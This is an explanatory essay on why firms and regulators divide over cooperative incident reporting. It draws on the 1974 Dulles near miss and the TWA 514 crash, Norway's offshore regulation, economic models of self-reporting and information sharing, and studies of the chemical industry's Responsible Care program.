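# Why firms and regulators divide over cooperative incident reporting

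## What cooperative incident reporting is and why it divides its participants

In cooperative incident reporting, firms report their failures and near misses to a regulator, to each other or to both, so that all of them can learn from the pooled reports. Airlines, nuclear plants and offshore oil operators have used versions of it for decades. More recently, lawmakers have begun to ask for incident reports from frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some firms build these reporting systems while others fight them, and regulators disagree among themselves about whether to take part. They are divided even though the case for sharing seems simple, since a firm that has just escaped a disaster knows something its competitors need to know.

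### A near miss at Dulles

In October 1974 a controller cleared an airliner for an approach to runway 12 at Dulles International Airport, near Washington. The captain took the clearance as permission to descend at once to 1,800 feet, the altitude printed on the side-view diagram of his chart. He had overlooked a higher minimum altitude for the stretch he was flying. The plane landed safely, and the crew discovered the mistake only when they reviewed the chart on the ground.

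Their airline had started an anonymous reporting program that January and promised not to punish pilots for anything they reported, and the crew used it. A company representative then contacted the Dulles tower and believed afterward that controllers would handle the approach differently in future. Several other company pilots looked at the chart and read it correctly. The airline decided it didn't need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator, and sent its crews a notice reminding them that a clearance for approach generally left them on their own.

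About six weeks later, on December 1, Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 received a clearance for the same runway that again specified no altitude. Its crew descended to 1,800 feet, below the chart's minimum of 3,400, and hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport. All 92 people aboard died, according to the FAA's accident summary, *Boeing 727-231*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the earlier flight in its 1975 accident report but did not name the airline. It was United, according to *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), an anniversary issue of the bulletin of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the national program that grew out of the crash.

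United had rather little to gain from sending its report to the whole industry, since it had already warned its own crews. A wider report might have led someone to redraw the chart, and it would have lowered the odds of a crash that frightened passengers away from every airline, but United would have shared those benefits with competitors who had done nothing to produce them. The drawbacks would have fallen on United alone. It had promised its pilots not to volunteer information to outside agencies that could identify them, and airlines dislike announcing that one of their jets came in too low over high ground.

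TWA had the most to gain from listening and almost nothing to lose. But a system in which airlines warn each other would later have obliged TWA to report its own embarrassing incidents too.

The FAA's position was more awkward than either. A full report would have warned the agency, before anyone died, that a known ambiguity in its own procedures was dangerous, but it would also have been evidence against the agency, which had already been warned. The Air Force had questioned the procedures in 1967, and TWA wrote in July 1970 that the meaning of an approach clearance without an altitude was potentially disastrous. The FAA replied that it would study the matter, issued an internal caution to controllers that December, and cancelled it the following June. The NTSB later listed the FAA's failure to act among the factors that contributed to the crash. Witnesses at the public hearing said that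 people kept unsafe conditions to themselves because they feared punitive action, so to receive more reports of this kind, the FAA would have had to give up some of its power to punish.

*Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, a chapter published by the National Academies, uses the episode to show that United's warning never reached other airlines. That is true and important, but the accident report also supports a harsher reading. The Air Force, TWA and, through the Dulles tower, United had each warned some part of the FAA about the same ambiguity, yet FAA witnesses testified that they had known of no potential misunderstanding. Collecting reports does little unless someone who receives them has a duty to act on them.

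### Incidents, reputations and secrets

An incident is an event in which a system or operation failed and caused harm or crossed a boundary set for it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some events are both. United's October flight was a near miss, and it was also an incident because the aircraft went below a published minimum altitude. Aviation writers tend to use "incident" for both kinds of event.

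NASA ASRS's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* gives several reasons why near misses are useful for learning. They happen far more often than accidents, the people involved survive and will usually talk if assured of protection, and most near misses create no legal liability. The last reason applies least well to other fields, because it weakens wherever the near miss is itself a violation that a regulator can fine. A safe harbor is therefore important, because it legally promises to spare a firm some penalty or liability if it reports in good faith.

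Two further terms describe what a firm has at stake. Reputational interdependence means that one firm's disaster tends to damage the standing of every firm in the industry. Proprietary information is technical or managerial knowledge that a firm keeps from competitors because it has commercial value. An honest account of an incident often includes such information, because explaining why a process failed means explaining how it works.

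Firms also differ in what they can do with a report, because some have trouble finding, investigating and correcting their own hazards. Large firms are often better at this work, but a firm's size doesn't determine its capability.

### From hidden information to shared ignorance

*Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen, 2015), a study of Norway's offshore oil and gas industry, gives the fullest account of why these interests conflict. Its argument starts from a distinction between two kinds of ignorance.

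The older theory of regulation is about information asymmetry, in which the firm knows more than the regulator about its risks and the cost of reducing them. The firm can exploit this advantage, for instance by exaggerating what a safety measure would cost. The regulator has to get enough information from the firm to write rules that serve the public and that firms can afford, while avoiding capture, meaning control of its decisions by the industry it regulates. The theory assumes that the firm already has the information the regulator needs.

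That assumption fails under uncertainty, when neither firm nor regulator can list the possible failures or give them probabilities. Sabel and colleagues illustrate the trouble with probabilities using the Macondo well, which blew out under the Deepwater Horizon rig in 2010. The Gulf of Mexico had about 50,000 offshore wells, but only 41 were high-temperature, high-pressure wells like Macondo. The failure databases could not show whether the blowout rate for such a well was closer to one in 50,000 or one in 41, because they left out relevant facts such as the kind of rock each well passed through.

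One explanation for the growing uncertainty is a change in how firms make things. Companies that once designed and built most of a product themselves increasingly buy complex subsystems from independent suppliers and work out the design jointly. This speeds up innovation, but it also speeds up the creation of hazards that no single company can see. The clearest example is an airbag that a supplier developed for General Motors. The airbag worked as intended, but some cars had faulty ignition switches. Over a period of years, the two parts interacted so that the airbags switched off just as crashes occurred, a danger that examining either part alone would not have revealed.

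When nobody knows what needs to be done, a regulator has to organize a joint search for the answer, because even clever questioning cannot get it from firms. Sabel and colleagues divide this search into two tasks.

The regulator begins by making firms look for hazards before they operate. Each firm submits a plan that names the risks of what it proposes to do, the measures that will reduce them, the tests that will show whether those measures work, and the way it will record the test results. Such plans will always miss something. So the regulator must also build up incident reporting, in which firms

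- register failures that could be precursors to a catastrophe;
- trace the root causes and correct them;
- alert others in a similar situation;
- protect current operations, and change the design requirements for the next generation of equipment.

The handling of the October flight at Dulles appears to have covered about half of that list. United recorded the event and partly worked out the cause, but it alerted only its own pilots. Clearer charts came only in the years after the crash.

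Regulators have accepted some of this. In 2015, Norway's offshore regulator replaced probability with uncertainty in its definition of risk (*Making sense of a new risk concept in the Norwegian petroleum regulations*, 2020). Writing from inside Maritime New Zealand, Warner (2025) writes in *Recognising, Responding, Readying* that the standard practice of risk-based regulation rests on the assumption that officials can find problems by analyzing past patterns, and that it falters once the future stops resembling the past.

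### How experimentalist regulation differs from its relatives

Sabel and his co-authors call their two-part system experimentalist regulation. It requires firms to plan for hazards, report failures and revise their plans based on the reports. Related approaches differ mainly in what the regulator believes it lacks.

Under prescriptive rules, the regulator believes it is missing very little. It specifies the equipment or procedure, and inspectors check that the firm has complied. This works when the hazard is familiar and firms are similar.

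Management-based regulation requires firms to plan. It is based on the assumptions that plants differ too much for a single rule to fit them all, and that managers overlook cheap improvements until someone makes them look. The standard example is the Massachusetts Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989, which required firms to draw up plans for using and producing fewer toxic chemicals, in the expectation that managers who found a profitable saving would carry it out unprompted. Sabel and colleagues cite the economist Lori Bennear's study of Massachusetts and 13 other states with similar laws, which found that toxic releases fell by 30 percent but that the effect lasted only for the six years after adoption. They infer that firms required only to plan make the savings within reach and then stop, because nothing obliges them to report results and plan again.

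Under responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in 1992, the regulator sorts firms by attitude, leaving cooperative ones largely alone and escalating penalties against those that behave badly. This is a sensible use of scarce inspectors, but experimentalists object that the regulator spends the least time with the best firms, so neither it nor anyone else learns how those firms perform so well.

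These categories are less distinct in practice. Sabel and colleagues warn against overstating the differences, and they class their model as a form of meta-regulation, in which the regulator supervises how firms regulate themselves. An agency can also use several of these methods at once, as the FAA did after the Dulles crash.

### Seven claims

Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2018) published the final version of the 2015 draft in *Regulation & Governance*, under the same main title and with the core argument repeated almost word for word in the abstract. The article appears to make a broader claim than the draft. The draft's subtitle placed the study in "the Norwegian Offshore Gas and Oil Industry", while the article's subtitle mentions only industry and regulation. The draft's abstract ended on "incident reporting based regulation", while the article's ends on "new forms of regulation".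 Norway is still the article's case, so its broader conclusion rests on a single national industry. Incident reporting also remains central to the article, appearing in the abstract and first among the keywords.

Neither abstract explains why the participants divide. That part of the argument is in the introduction to the 2015 draft, which makes seven claims:

1. Uncertainty shrinks the firm's information advantage over the regulator, and so raises the return to cooperation.
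2. A shared reputation favors cooperation, because one firm's disaster taints the rest.
3. Capable firms may prefer to build reporting systems internally and extend them to key suppliers by contract. That spares them from working with weaker partners and from showing proprietary techniques to competitors.
4. Less capable firms resist exposing their weaknesses to outsiders, and would rather protest new requirements that they may be unable to meet.
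5. Trade associations, which represent both sorts of firm, face pressure from some members to organize reporting and from others to oppose it.
6. Some regulators see cooperation as a way to hold firms accountable when conditions change quickly. Others see it as an abdication of public authority.
7. Regulation is moving from compliance with fixed rules toward a duty to collaborate in finding and reducing new risks, often only after a catastrophe.

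The support for these claims is uneven. The idea that uncertainty shrinks the firm's advantage rests on reasoning, not measurement. Some Norwegian firms did set up joint forums on their own initiative, which suggests that they knew how much they did not know. But the reasoning has a gap. Uncertainty is about what has not happened yet, and once an incident has happened, the firm involved knows about it and nobody else does. Before October 1974, no airline could have told the FAA that the runway 12 chart would lead a crew to descend to 1,800 feet too early, but afterwards United could. Every incident gives a firm new information that others lack, and the firm then has to decide whether to share it. So uncertainty may well make cooperation more valuable without making any particular report easier to obtain.

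The claim about shared reputation draws on work by Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton on why businesses go further on environmental protection than the law demands. The paper's own Norwegian interviews and meetings complicate this claim. Some oil companies kept their managers out of the industry's forums partly because they feared that incident information would damage their reputation. Concern for reputation can therefore encourage or discourage disclosure, because disclosure helps the industry's reputation but hurts the disclosing firm's, and the firm feels the harm first. Confidential or anonymous reporting should reduce that harm, which is presumably why United's program and the later national system both offered it.

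The claims about capable firms, less capable firms and trade associations have much less evidence behind them. All three appear in one short passage, in hedged language (capable firms "may think it more prudent" to act alone), with two citations at its end. Both cited studies, by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, examine whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, reduced pollution and accidents. That is a different question from why a strong or weak firm would stay away.

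The draft gives Shell's internal system, Learning from Incidents, as an example. The system has a procedure for challenging an incident's severity rating, because the true severity may become clear only after the first estimate has triggered an investigation. Investigators also look for organizational causes behind equipment failures. If a crane's suspension wire snaps, the immediate remedy may be thicker wire, but they also ask how the design process let the wrong wire through. Staff at other facilities with similar risks then work through the case and often improve on the original remedy. The example shows that a capable firm can build something better than the voluntary industry scheme, but not that Shell built its system to avoid sharing. According to the draft, the industry's own guidelines had come close to the best company practice.

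Of the seven claims, the one about less capable firms has the least evidence. It is not supported by any named example of a firm that resisted because it was weak, and the description of the Norwegian companies that held back does not sort them by ability. The claim is still plausible, and if it is right, uniform requirements will provoke the most resistance from the firms whose hazards most need attention. *When risks cannot be seen* (2017), a study of new production processes in safety-critical industries, proposes one way to avoid this, which is for regulators to revise standards periodically and treat groups of companies differently according to their technological capabilities.

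The Norwegian case partly supports the point about trade associations. The industry body there could not make its members do anything they had not agreed to, which shows that it was weak. We can infer less from this about whether rival groups of members wanted opposite things from it.

The draft's account of the division among regulators cites the law professor Rena Steinzor, a critic of cooperation, but no supporters. Fiorino's article on rethinking American environmental regulation provides better evidence of the split. Fiorino reports that outside critics saw efforts to overhaul the system as an excuse to remove controls on industry. Enforcement and program staff inside the agencies were often skeptical too, because they feared that flexibility for firms would lead to changes that undermined the whole system. Staff within a single agency can therefore disagree about cooperation, and a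 firm deciding whether to report may not know which side will read its report.

### Is regulation really moving in one direction?

The claim that regulation is shifting toward a duty to collaborate has the most supporting material, but is also the easiest to overstate. Sabel and colleagues call this change a "tectonic shift" and cite examples from food, aviation, medicines, cars and finance.

Medicines fit the claim fairly well. Between 2004 and 2007, a series of serious incidents showed that the Food and Drug Administration could not keep track of the harmful effects of drugs it had approved. A 2007 review edited by Kathleen Stratton and colleagues explained that trials before approval would never be enough, because they are too short to detect long-term effects and exclude patients with other illnesses, who will later take the drug. Congress responded that year by giving the agency the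 power to order further studies after approval. The authors concede that even here the reporting system still had conspicuous gaps.

Cars are a more troubling example. A 2000 law required manufacturers to notify the road safety regulator of defects, and of injuries and deaths involving their products. General Motors still took a decade to identify the interaction between its airbags and its ignition switches, because its internal systems for detecting errors were faulty. A firm can report only the problems it has noticed. In 2014 the regulator got the company to agree to report monthly on its repairs to those internal systems.

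The financial example barely fits cooperative incident reporting. Guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told firms that create financial products to have systems for managing the risks in a product's design. As the paper describes it, the guidance involves no pooling of incidents.

These examples were also chosen because they fit, with no count of the industries in which regulators responded to a disaster with more fixed rules. The Dulles crash shows why such a count would matter. It led to a national reporting system, but also to an order that every air carrier aircraft carry a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when the ground is approaching too fast. The order was a traditional prescriptive rule, and the FAA describes it as the most significant action to follow from the accident.

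Wansley (2016), in *Regulation of Emerging Risks*, instead predicts delay. American agencies need a lot of information before they can issue a rule, so they wait when a technology is new and its effects are unclear. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and gains political power, and by the time the agency has its evidence, the industry is able to block regulation. Wansley's examples include fracking, e-cigarettes and autonomous vehicles. If he is right, uncertainty leads first to inaction, at the stage when a habit of reporting would be easiest to establish.

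Hurwitz and Manne (2023) describe legal obstacles that an American agency could face if it did want to act early. A court may find a rule arbitrary if the agency expressly bases it on uncertain information. A rule that changes as new events occur may deny firms due process, because they cannot tell in advance what the law requires. Regulating under uncertainty also almost inevitably means that the legislature gives the agency even more discretion. All three objections bear on the defining feature of experimentalist regulation, which is that agencies revise requirements as reports arrive.

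## What economic models predict about reporting and sharing

Sabel and colleagues explain the division among firms by describing their motives. Economists have modeled similar motives mathematically, mostly for polluters, companies that suffer computer break-ins and firms looking for investors. Their models separate the decision to tell an authority that could punish the firm from the decision to tell competitors that could use the information for free. United faced both decisions together after its October flight. The equations also show how strong a motive has to be before a firm changes its mind, which is hard to show in words alone.

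### Reporting to an authority that can punish

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, set out to explain why enforcers treat offenders who report themselves more leniently. In their model, a firm can commit an act that benefits it and harms others, and the benefit varies by firm. An authority examines firms at random, each with probability p. An examination costs money but always reveals whether the firm committed the act, and a guilty firm then pays a penalty s. A firm that reports itself beforehand pays a different penalty, r, and is not examined. Firms are risk-neutral, so they care only about what they pay on average.

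A guilty firm that reports pays r for certain. If it stays silent, it pays s with probability p and otherwise nothing, so its average cost is p times s. It therefore reports only if

r ≤ ps.

For example, a firm that faces a one-in-ten chance of detection and a $1 million fine will report if doing so costs it no more than $100,000.

The authority does best to set r equal to ps. Causing harm then costs a firm the same on average as it did when nobody could report, so the same firms still cause harm. But they now report it, so the authority has to examine only the other firms. If a fifth of firms cause harm and report it, the authority spends a fifth less on examinations. The reporting condition also holds when a firm causes harm by accident and reports it afterward, which is closer to an industrial incident.

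Later work found further benefits of self-reporting. *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement* (Innes, 1999) added cleanup to the model. A firm that hides a spill cleans it up only if the authority catches the firm, so more reporting leads to more cleanup. *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement* (Innes, 2001) considered the money that violators save by reporting instead of trying to avoid detection.

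All of these gains come from cheaper enforcement and faster repair. The authority already knows what sort of harm it is looking for, and mainly learns from a report who was responsible. Cooperative incident reporting aims at learning from incidents instead, but the same condition still applies to a firm that fears punishment.

That condition explains why a safe harbor matters most where detection is least likely. The FAA had almost no chance of discovering on its own that United's crew had misread a chart, so the average penalty for staying silent was close to zero. Any real penalty for reporting would probably have kept the crew quiet. For the same reason, forgiving them gave up very little deterrence.

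Leniency weakens deterrence more where inspectors are effective. Suppose the authority in the $1 million example cuts the penalty for firms that report from $100,000 to $20,000. A firm that would gain $50,000 from causing the harm will now cause it and report it, whereas the higher penalty would have deterred it. Critics who say cooperative regulators are soft on industry have a point in cases like this, but only measurement can show how common such cases are.

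The fine is also rarely the whole cost of reporting. A report can bring lawsuits, drive away customers or reveal a technique to competitors. Call these other costs k. A firm that the authority catches usually bears them too, so the condition becomes

r + k ≤ p(s + k).

If k is $200,000 in the same example, silence costs the firm $120,000 on average, so it will keep quiet even if the authority waives the whole fine. A safe harbor that covers only the regulator's own penalties would therefore fail. To work, it would also have to lower k, perhaps by keeping reports confidential or barring their use in court. The same would be true of a safe harbor for AI developers.

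Firms have even less reason to report near misses that break no rule. The penalty s is zero in these cases, so reporting always leaves the firm worse off than silence, however lenient the authority is. The firm needs some other incentive to report, such as a legal duty or the chance to learn from other firms' reports.

### Sharing with competitors

The chance to learn from other firms is a weaker reason to share information than it sounds. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, studied the industry groups that the American government had encouraged so that companies could warn each other about break-ins. In their model, two firms each spend money on security and share some fraction of what they learn from it. Each firm wants to minimize its security spending plus its expected losses from break-ins.

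If someone enforces the sharing, both firms benefit. Suppose each would spend 10 on its own but must now share half of what it learns. (The figures are invented, but they follow the equations in the simplest version of the model.) Each firm then spends about 6.7 and gets the equivalent of another 3.3 from its partner, so both are exactly as safe as before for a third less money.

Now let one firm stop sharing while its partner continues. The partner receives nothing and goes back to spending 10. The firm that broke the agreement still receives the equivalent of 5, so it needs to spend only 5 itself. It has saved money by cheating, and its partner gets nothing in return for continuing to share. Gordon and colleagues conclude that when firms choose for themselves how much to share, the only equilibrium is for both to share nothing. (An equilibrium is an outcome in which neither firm could do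 better by changing its own choice alone.)

Because of free riding, sharing information makes a firm worse off even when sending it costs nothing. A well-informed partner spends less on its own security and so has less to share in return.

Enforced sharing doesn't necessarily make anyone safer, because firms may respond by spending less on security. In one example from Gordon and colleagues, sharing raises the probability of a breach from about 0.185 percent to 0.194 percent, although the firm's total costs fall. The model includes only the members' own losses, so this trade-off would be a bad one in an industry where disasters kill outsiders.

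Gordon and colleagues propose charging each member for the losses its partners suffer, minus a fixed rebate, so that each firm would care about the others' losses as much as its own. Reputational interdependence should have a similar effect without any fee, because a firm that suffers when its competitor has a disaster already bears part of the damage. The model leaves this out by assuming that one firm's breach neither helps nor hurts the other, although Gordon and colleagues point out that a firm that gains customers when a rival is breached would have even more reason to keep quiet.

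Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers. In their model, two firms that sell similar products first decide how much to spend on security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Sharing is risky because reports can leak and frighten customers away. In 2003, for example, Next Generation Software Services cut its ties with a government-sponsored reporting center after accusing it of passing information about security flaws to third parties. But sharing also makes customers more confident in the rival's product. This can help the firm that shared, because a rival with stronger demand raises its prices, which allows the first firm to raise its own.

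If this boost to demand exists, the two firms therefore share some information, but never all of it. If one firm's disclosures reduce demand for the other's product, perhaps because customers decide that the whole industry is unsafe, neither firm shares anything. Firms share more when their products are close substitutes, because they then gain more from easing price competition. They also share more if they join one after the other, because the first firm to commit encourages the next to follow.

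Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the first bit of sharing gains a firm more through customer confidence than it loses through leaks, and that the last bit does not, so their prediction of a moderate amount of sharing follows almost directly. The incentive to share weakens if sharing also lowers a rival's cost of serving each customer, since the rival can then cut its prices. It also depends on customers knowing which firms share. Confidential reporting reduces the damage from leaks but makes it harder for customers to reward the firms that report.

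In the model, larger firms share more because they can spread the benefit over more sales. But a preliminary extension suggested that a firm that is better than its rival at using shared information may have less incentive to share. Large firms are often highly capable too, so the same company may have one reason to join a reporting pool and another to stay out.

### One large firm and four small ones

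Most of these results concern two similar firms, whereas Sabel and colleagues are interested in unequal firms. An example with invented numbers shows how inequality can break up a pool that would benefit everyone.

Suppose an industry has 100 near misses a year, 80 at one large firm and 5 at each of four small firms. Only firms that report can see what the others have reported. Receiving a report is worth 1 to the large firm, which has engineers to study it, and 0.1 to a small firm. Making a report costs the large firm 0.3 and a small firm 2. If every near miss is reported, the lower risk of a disaster saves the large firm 10 and each small firm 1. Partial reporting saves them proportionately less. Firms that don't report also benefit from the lower risk, because a disaster anywhere would hurt them too.

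| | Large firm, all report | Each small firm, all report | Large firm, small firms stay out | Each small firm, reporting cost halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of reports received | 20 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |
| Cost of reports made | −24 | −10 | −24 | −5 |
| Disaster losses saved by its own reports | 8 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.05 |
| Net gain from reporting | 4 | −0.45 | −16 | 4.55 |

The disaster row includes only what a firm's own reports save it, because the firm benefits from other firms' reports whether or not it joins. The large firm supplies 80 percent of the reports, so its own reports account for 8 of the 10 it saves. A small firm supplies 5 percent, which saves it 0.05.

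When everyone reports, the large firm nets 20 − 24 + 8 = 4, but each small firm nets 9.5 − 10 + 0.05 = −0.45, so the small firms leave. The large firm would then send in 80 reports, receive none, and net −24 + 8 = −16, so it leaves too. It would leave even if only one small firm did, because it would then receive 15 reports and net 15 − 24 + 8 = −1.

All five firms are nevertheless better off with a full pool than with no pool. If we count the whole saving from fewer disasters, the large firm is ahead by 6 and each small firm by 0.5. A small firm leaves because it would be ahead by 0.95 if the others kept pooling without it, but the others stop pooling too.

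Halving the small firms' reporting cost gives each of them 4.55 and keeps the pool going, but a cut from 2 to 1.9 per report is enough to keep them reporting. The large firm could pay for the help, since the four small firms need 1.8 in total and the large firm gains 4 from reporting. The trade association might arrange this by employing a shared investigator.

Exempting small firms, a common way to spare them the cost of regulation, would do the opposite. If the law required only the large firm to report, that firm would lose 16, while each small firm would gain 0.8 without doing anything, more than the 0.5 it gets from the full pool. The small firms would have good reason to lobby for their exemption, and the large firm to fight the whole system.

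The order in which firms leave depends on the values assumed. If the large firm valued each small firm's report at less than 0.8 instead of 1, it would leave first, which is closer to what Sabel and colleagues expect of capable firms. A small firm that could learn a lot from the large firm's 80 reports would have the strongest reason to stay.

### Compelling firms to report, or threatening to

The obvious way to hold such a pool together is to make reporting compulsory. The threat of punishment for silence then brings back the condition from Kaplow and Shavell's model in a slightly different form. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, analyzed laws that require companies to report computer break-ins to an authority, which can then advise others. Reporting costs a firm an amount q in paperwork and lost reputation. If the firm keeps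 quiet, auditors visit it with probability a, and if they do, it pays q anyway plus a sanction S. It reports if q is no greater than a(q + S), or in other words if

a ≥ q/(q + S).

The regulator has to audit one firm in six if the sanction is five times the cost of disclosure, and half of all firms if the two are equal. A regulator with few inspectors therefore needs heavy sanctions.

Heavy sanctions also punish honest firms, because an audit can show that a firm failed to report a break-in but not whether the firm concealed it or never noticed it. Laube and Böhme make the optimistic assumption that firms miss one break-in in five. They find that a mandate works best when break-ins spread easily between firms, disclosure costs firms little, firms detect most break-ins, and the authority turns reports into useful advice. The FAA would not have met the last condition before the Dulles crash,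 because it left warnings unused.

A mandate also changes how firms spend their money. Laube and Böhme's *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* models detecting break-ins and preventing them as separate expenses. Because firms can face sanctions for break-ins they failed to notice, they spend more on detection and less on prevention than would be best for the model's two firms together. Raising the sanction increases spending on detection but not on prevention. This may be less of a flaw in industries where firms don't know their own hazards, as with General Motors and its airbags.

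Requiring firms to report is also easier than ensuring that their reports are good. *Duopoly insurers’ incentives for data quality under a mandatory cyber data sharing* (Barreto, Reinert and colleagues, 2023) models two insurers that sell cover against cyberattacks without knowing how much the claims will cost. Each chooses how many policies to offer and how much to spend on improving its data. Under compulsory sharing, neither can withhold its data, but either can share poor data. Because better data would also help its competitor, each insurer has less reason to pay for them. In some circumstances, at most one insurer then invests in data quality, whereas both would have done so without the law.

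Some evidence suggests that the worry is realistic. Barreto and colleagues cite a review of every incident report that Swedish authorities received in 2020 under a European network security law, which found the economic information incomplete and sometimes hard to interpret. They also describe focus groups with 12 cyber insurance professionals, all of whom were concerned about how a shared dataset would affect their competitive position. Participants asked why established insurers would give up an advantage to newcomers. The focus groups offer direct but very limited support for the claim that firms with good information prefer to keep it to themselves.

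A regulator might do better by threatening a mandate than by imposing one. In *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019) model two firms that compete for an investor's money. Each firm decides in advance how informative its reports will be, and a regulator can impose a costly disclosure standard. The firms mostly disclose just enough to make regulation not worth its cost, so they have to reveal more when regulation would cost less.

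Firms have difficulty deciding who should reveal the information. They can often prevent regulation by disclosing equally when regulation would be expensive. If it would be cheaper, they may be able to prevent it only if one firm discloses more than the other, which leaves one of them worse off. If each waits for the other to disclose first, they are regulated anyway. This explains the pressure on trade associations more clearly than Sabel and colleagues do, because an association that wants to avoid regulation may have to ask some members to disclose more than others.

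Suijs and Wielhouwer see an advantage in this arrangement because a regulator may need only the market leaders to sign up. In some cases, investors do better under the threat of regulation than under the regulation itself. But the argument doesn't transfer easily from finance to safety. An investor with good information about one firm can invest in that firm, but if a hazard exists only in another firm's equipment, an engineer learns little about it from a market leader's reports.

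### Near misses that never reach the firm

Most of these models treat the firm as a single decision-maker that knows whatever anyone inside it knows. In practice, a pilot, a driller or a maintenance contractor sees a near miss first and decides whether to mention it. In *Prevent or Report*, Bakshi and Peura (2022) give a reason unrelated to punishment for these workers to stay silent.

The managing firm can't observe how careful a contractor is, so it has to pay enough to make care worthwhile. When the contractor reports a near miss, the firm can find the root cause and redesign the process so that safety depends less on the contractor's care. The firm can then pay the contractor less, as it does in an earlier version of *Prevent or Report* that dealt only with contractors. A contractor who understands this will hide the near miss and continue to be careful.

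A safe harbor does not give this contractor a reason to report, because the contractor does not fear a penalty. A payment for useful reports might work better, or a contract that protects the contractor's income after a redesign. Bakshi and Peura find that even when the contractor is willing to report, the firm sometimes prefers not to record near misses and to increase the rewards for precaution instead. Whether the contractor withholds reports or the firm chooses not to record near misses, the firm misses a chance to make the process itself safer, and a regulator that relies on the firm's records will not learn of that chance.

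Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news*, had already found a more general form of the problem. A worker learns early that a project is likely to fail, and the manager would like to know. The manager can get this warning at no cost only if she won't use it to change the outcome. If she intervenes, the result depends less on the worker's initial effort, so rewarding good results gives the worker less reason to work hard.

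This is a problem for incident reporting, because people collect warnings to change the outcome. A firm or regulator that intends to act on warnings should expect to offer money or leniency in return for them, or to accept weaker incentives for care.

### Hazards that nobody has counted

These models assume that people know what can go wrong and roughly how often. The authority in Kaplow and Shavell's model recognizes harm whenever it examines a firm that has caused it. Laube and Böhme's auditors find every break-in. The scheme that would charge members for each other's losses works only if everyone knows how likely those losses are. Barreto and colleagues use a bell curve for the cost of claims to keep the mathematics manageable, but accept that research on cyber losses typically finds more extreme outcomes than a bell curve allows. The example of the five firms assumes that there are exactly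 100 near misses and that every report is worth the same to a given firm.

Sabel and colleagues deny that firms in fast-changing industries can know these things. If they are right, the reporting condition still holds, but firms can only guess at p. An inspector is unlikely to find a kind of failure that nobody has imagined, so the average penalty for hiding one is close to zero. The case for leniency is therefore strongest for the most unusual failures, which are also the ones that others most need to hear about. The case for relying on audits is weaker, because audits work best when the auditor knows what to look for.

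Uncertainty makes calculations about sharing even less reliable. When a hazard lies in the interaction of two parts, as it did at General Motors, a report on one part may be worth little until a report on the other arrives. The value of a pool therefore doesn't rise steadily with the number of reports, and no firm can calculate beforehand what membership is worth. Some firms may join for that reason, since they might need the next warning. Others will go by the value they can see. The large firm in the example would turn down 20 small-firm reports that it valued at 0.7 each, even if one of them contained the missing information about the hazard behind its next accident.

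## What statistical studies of industry safety programs found

Researchers have tested some of these predictions on American chemical companies, mainly because the data are available. Since 1987, American manufacturers have had to report each plant's releases of listed toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and outsiders can compare firms this closely in few other industries. The studies measure pollution, accidents, fines and share prices, but none measures whether a firm learned anything from a competitor's incident, so they test the motives for joining and reporting better than the benefits.

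### Who joined Responsible Care

In December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Most Americans made little distinction between chemical companies. By 1990, only 14 percent viewed the industry favorably, down from 30 percent in 1980, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000). The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, had responded in October 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt.

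Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices, in areas such as process safety and emergency response, and its principles asked firms to share their experiences with others in the business. The codes set no targets. A firm had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much, so a campaign to save office paper might have been enough. Each firm graded its own progress once a year, and no outsider checked the grades. The association, whose approach one board member described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had expelled no firm for falling short.

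Trade associations rarely regulate their members even this lightly. Jennifer Nash, who has surveyed their environmental codes, finds such codes only in industries that the public and the government consider untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the program in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants. To compare plants that differed in size and in the chemicals they released, the researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business normally released, and scored each plant by how far its releases were from that amount.

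Members were larger than other chemical companies, more specialized in chemicals and better known, as measured by how many business students recognized their names. They also released more pollution than similar companies did and worked in dirtier branches of the industry.

Economists call this adverse selection, meaning that a program attracts the worst performers. A dirty firm gains more from other firms' advice because it hasn't yet made the easy improvements. It also benefits more from the program's good reputation after an accident or in a lawsuit. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) lists adverse selection alongside free riding and moral hazard, which here means adopting a code on paper without doing the work. The paper draws partly on a comparison of four associations' programs by Lenox and Nash.

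Some of these firms had little choice, though, because companies that already belonged to the association in 1989 had to accept the program or leave. The 1990 membership therefore reflects interest in lobbying as much as interest in Responsible Care. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are better evidence. They were also larger and dirtier than those that stayed out, although the link with dirtiness was weaker.

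### Pollution after joining

King and Lenox found that members improved more slowly than other firms, so even if members started out dirtier, they were not catching up. The gap was small, about a tenth of the typical spread in yearly improvement, but statistically significant.

Comparing members with other firms could mislead if the two groups differed in ways the data didn't capture. A second analysis therefore compared each company only with itself over time, and the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this method relies on companies that joined or left partway through the period, and most did neither. The safest reading is that there was no sign of a benefit and only weak evidence of harm.

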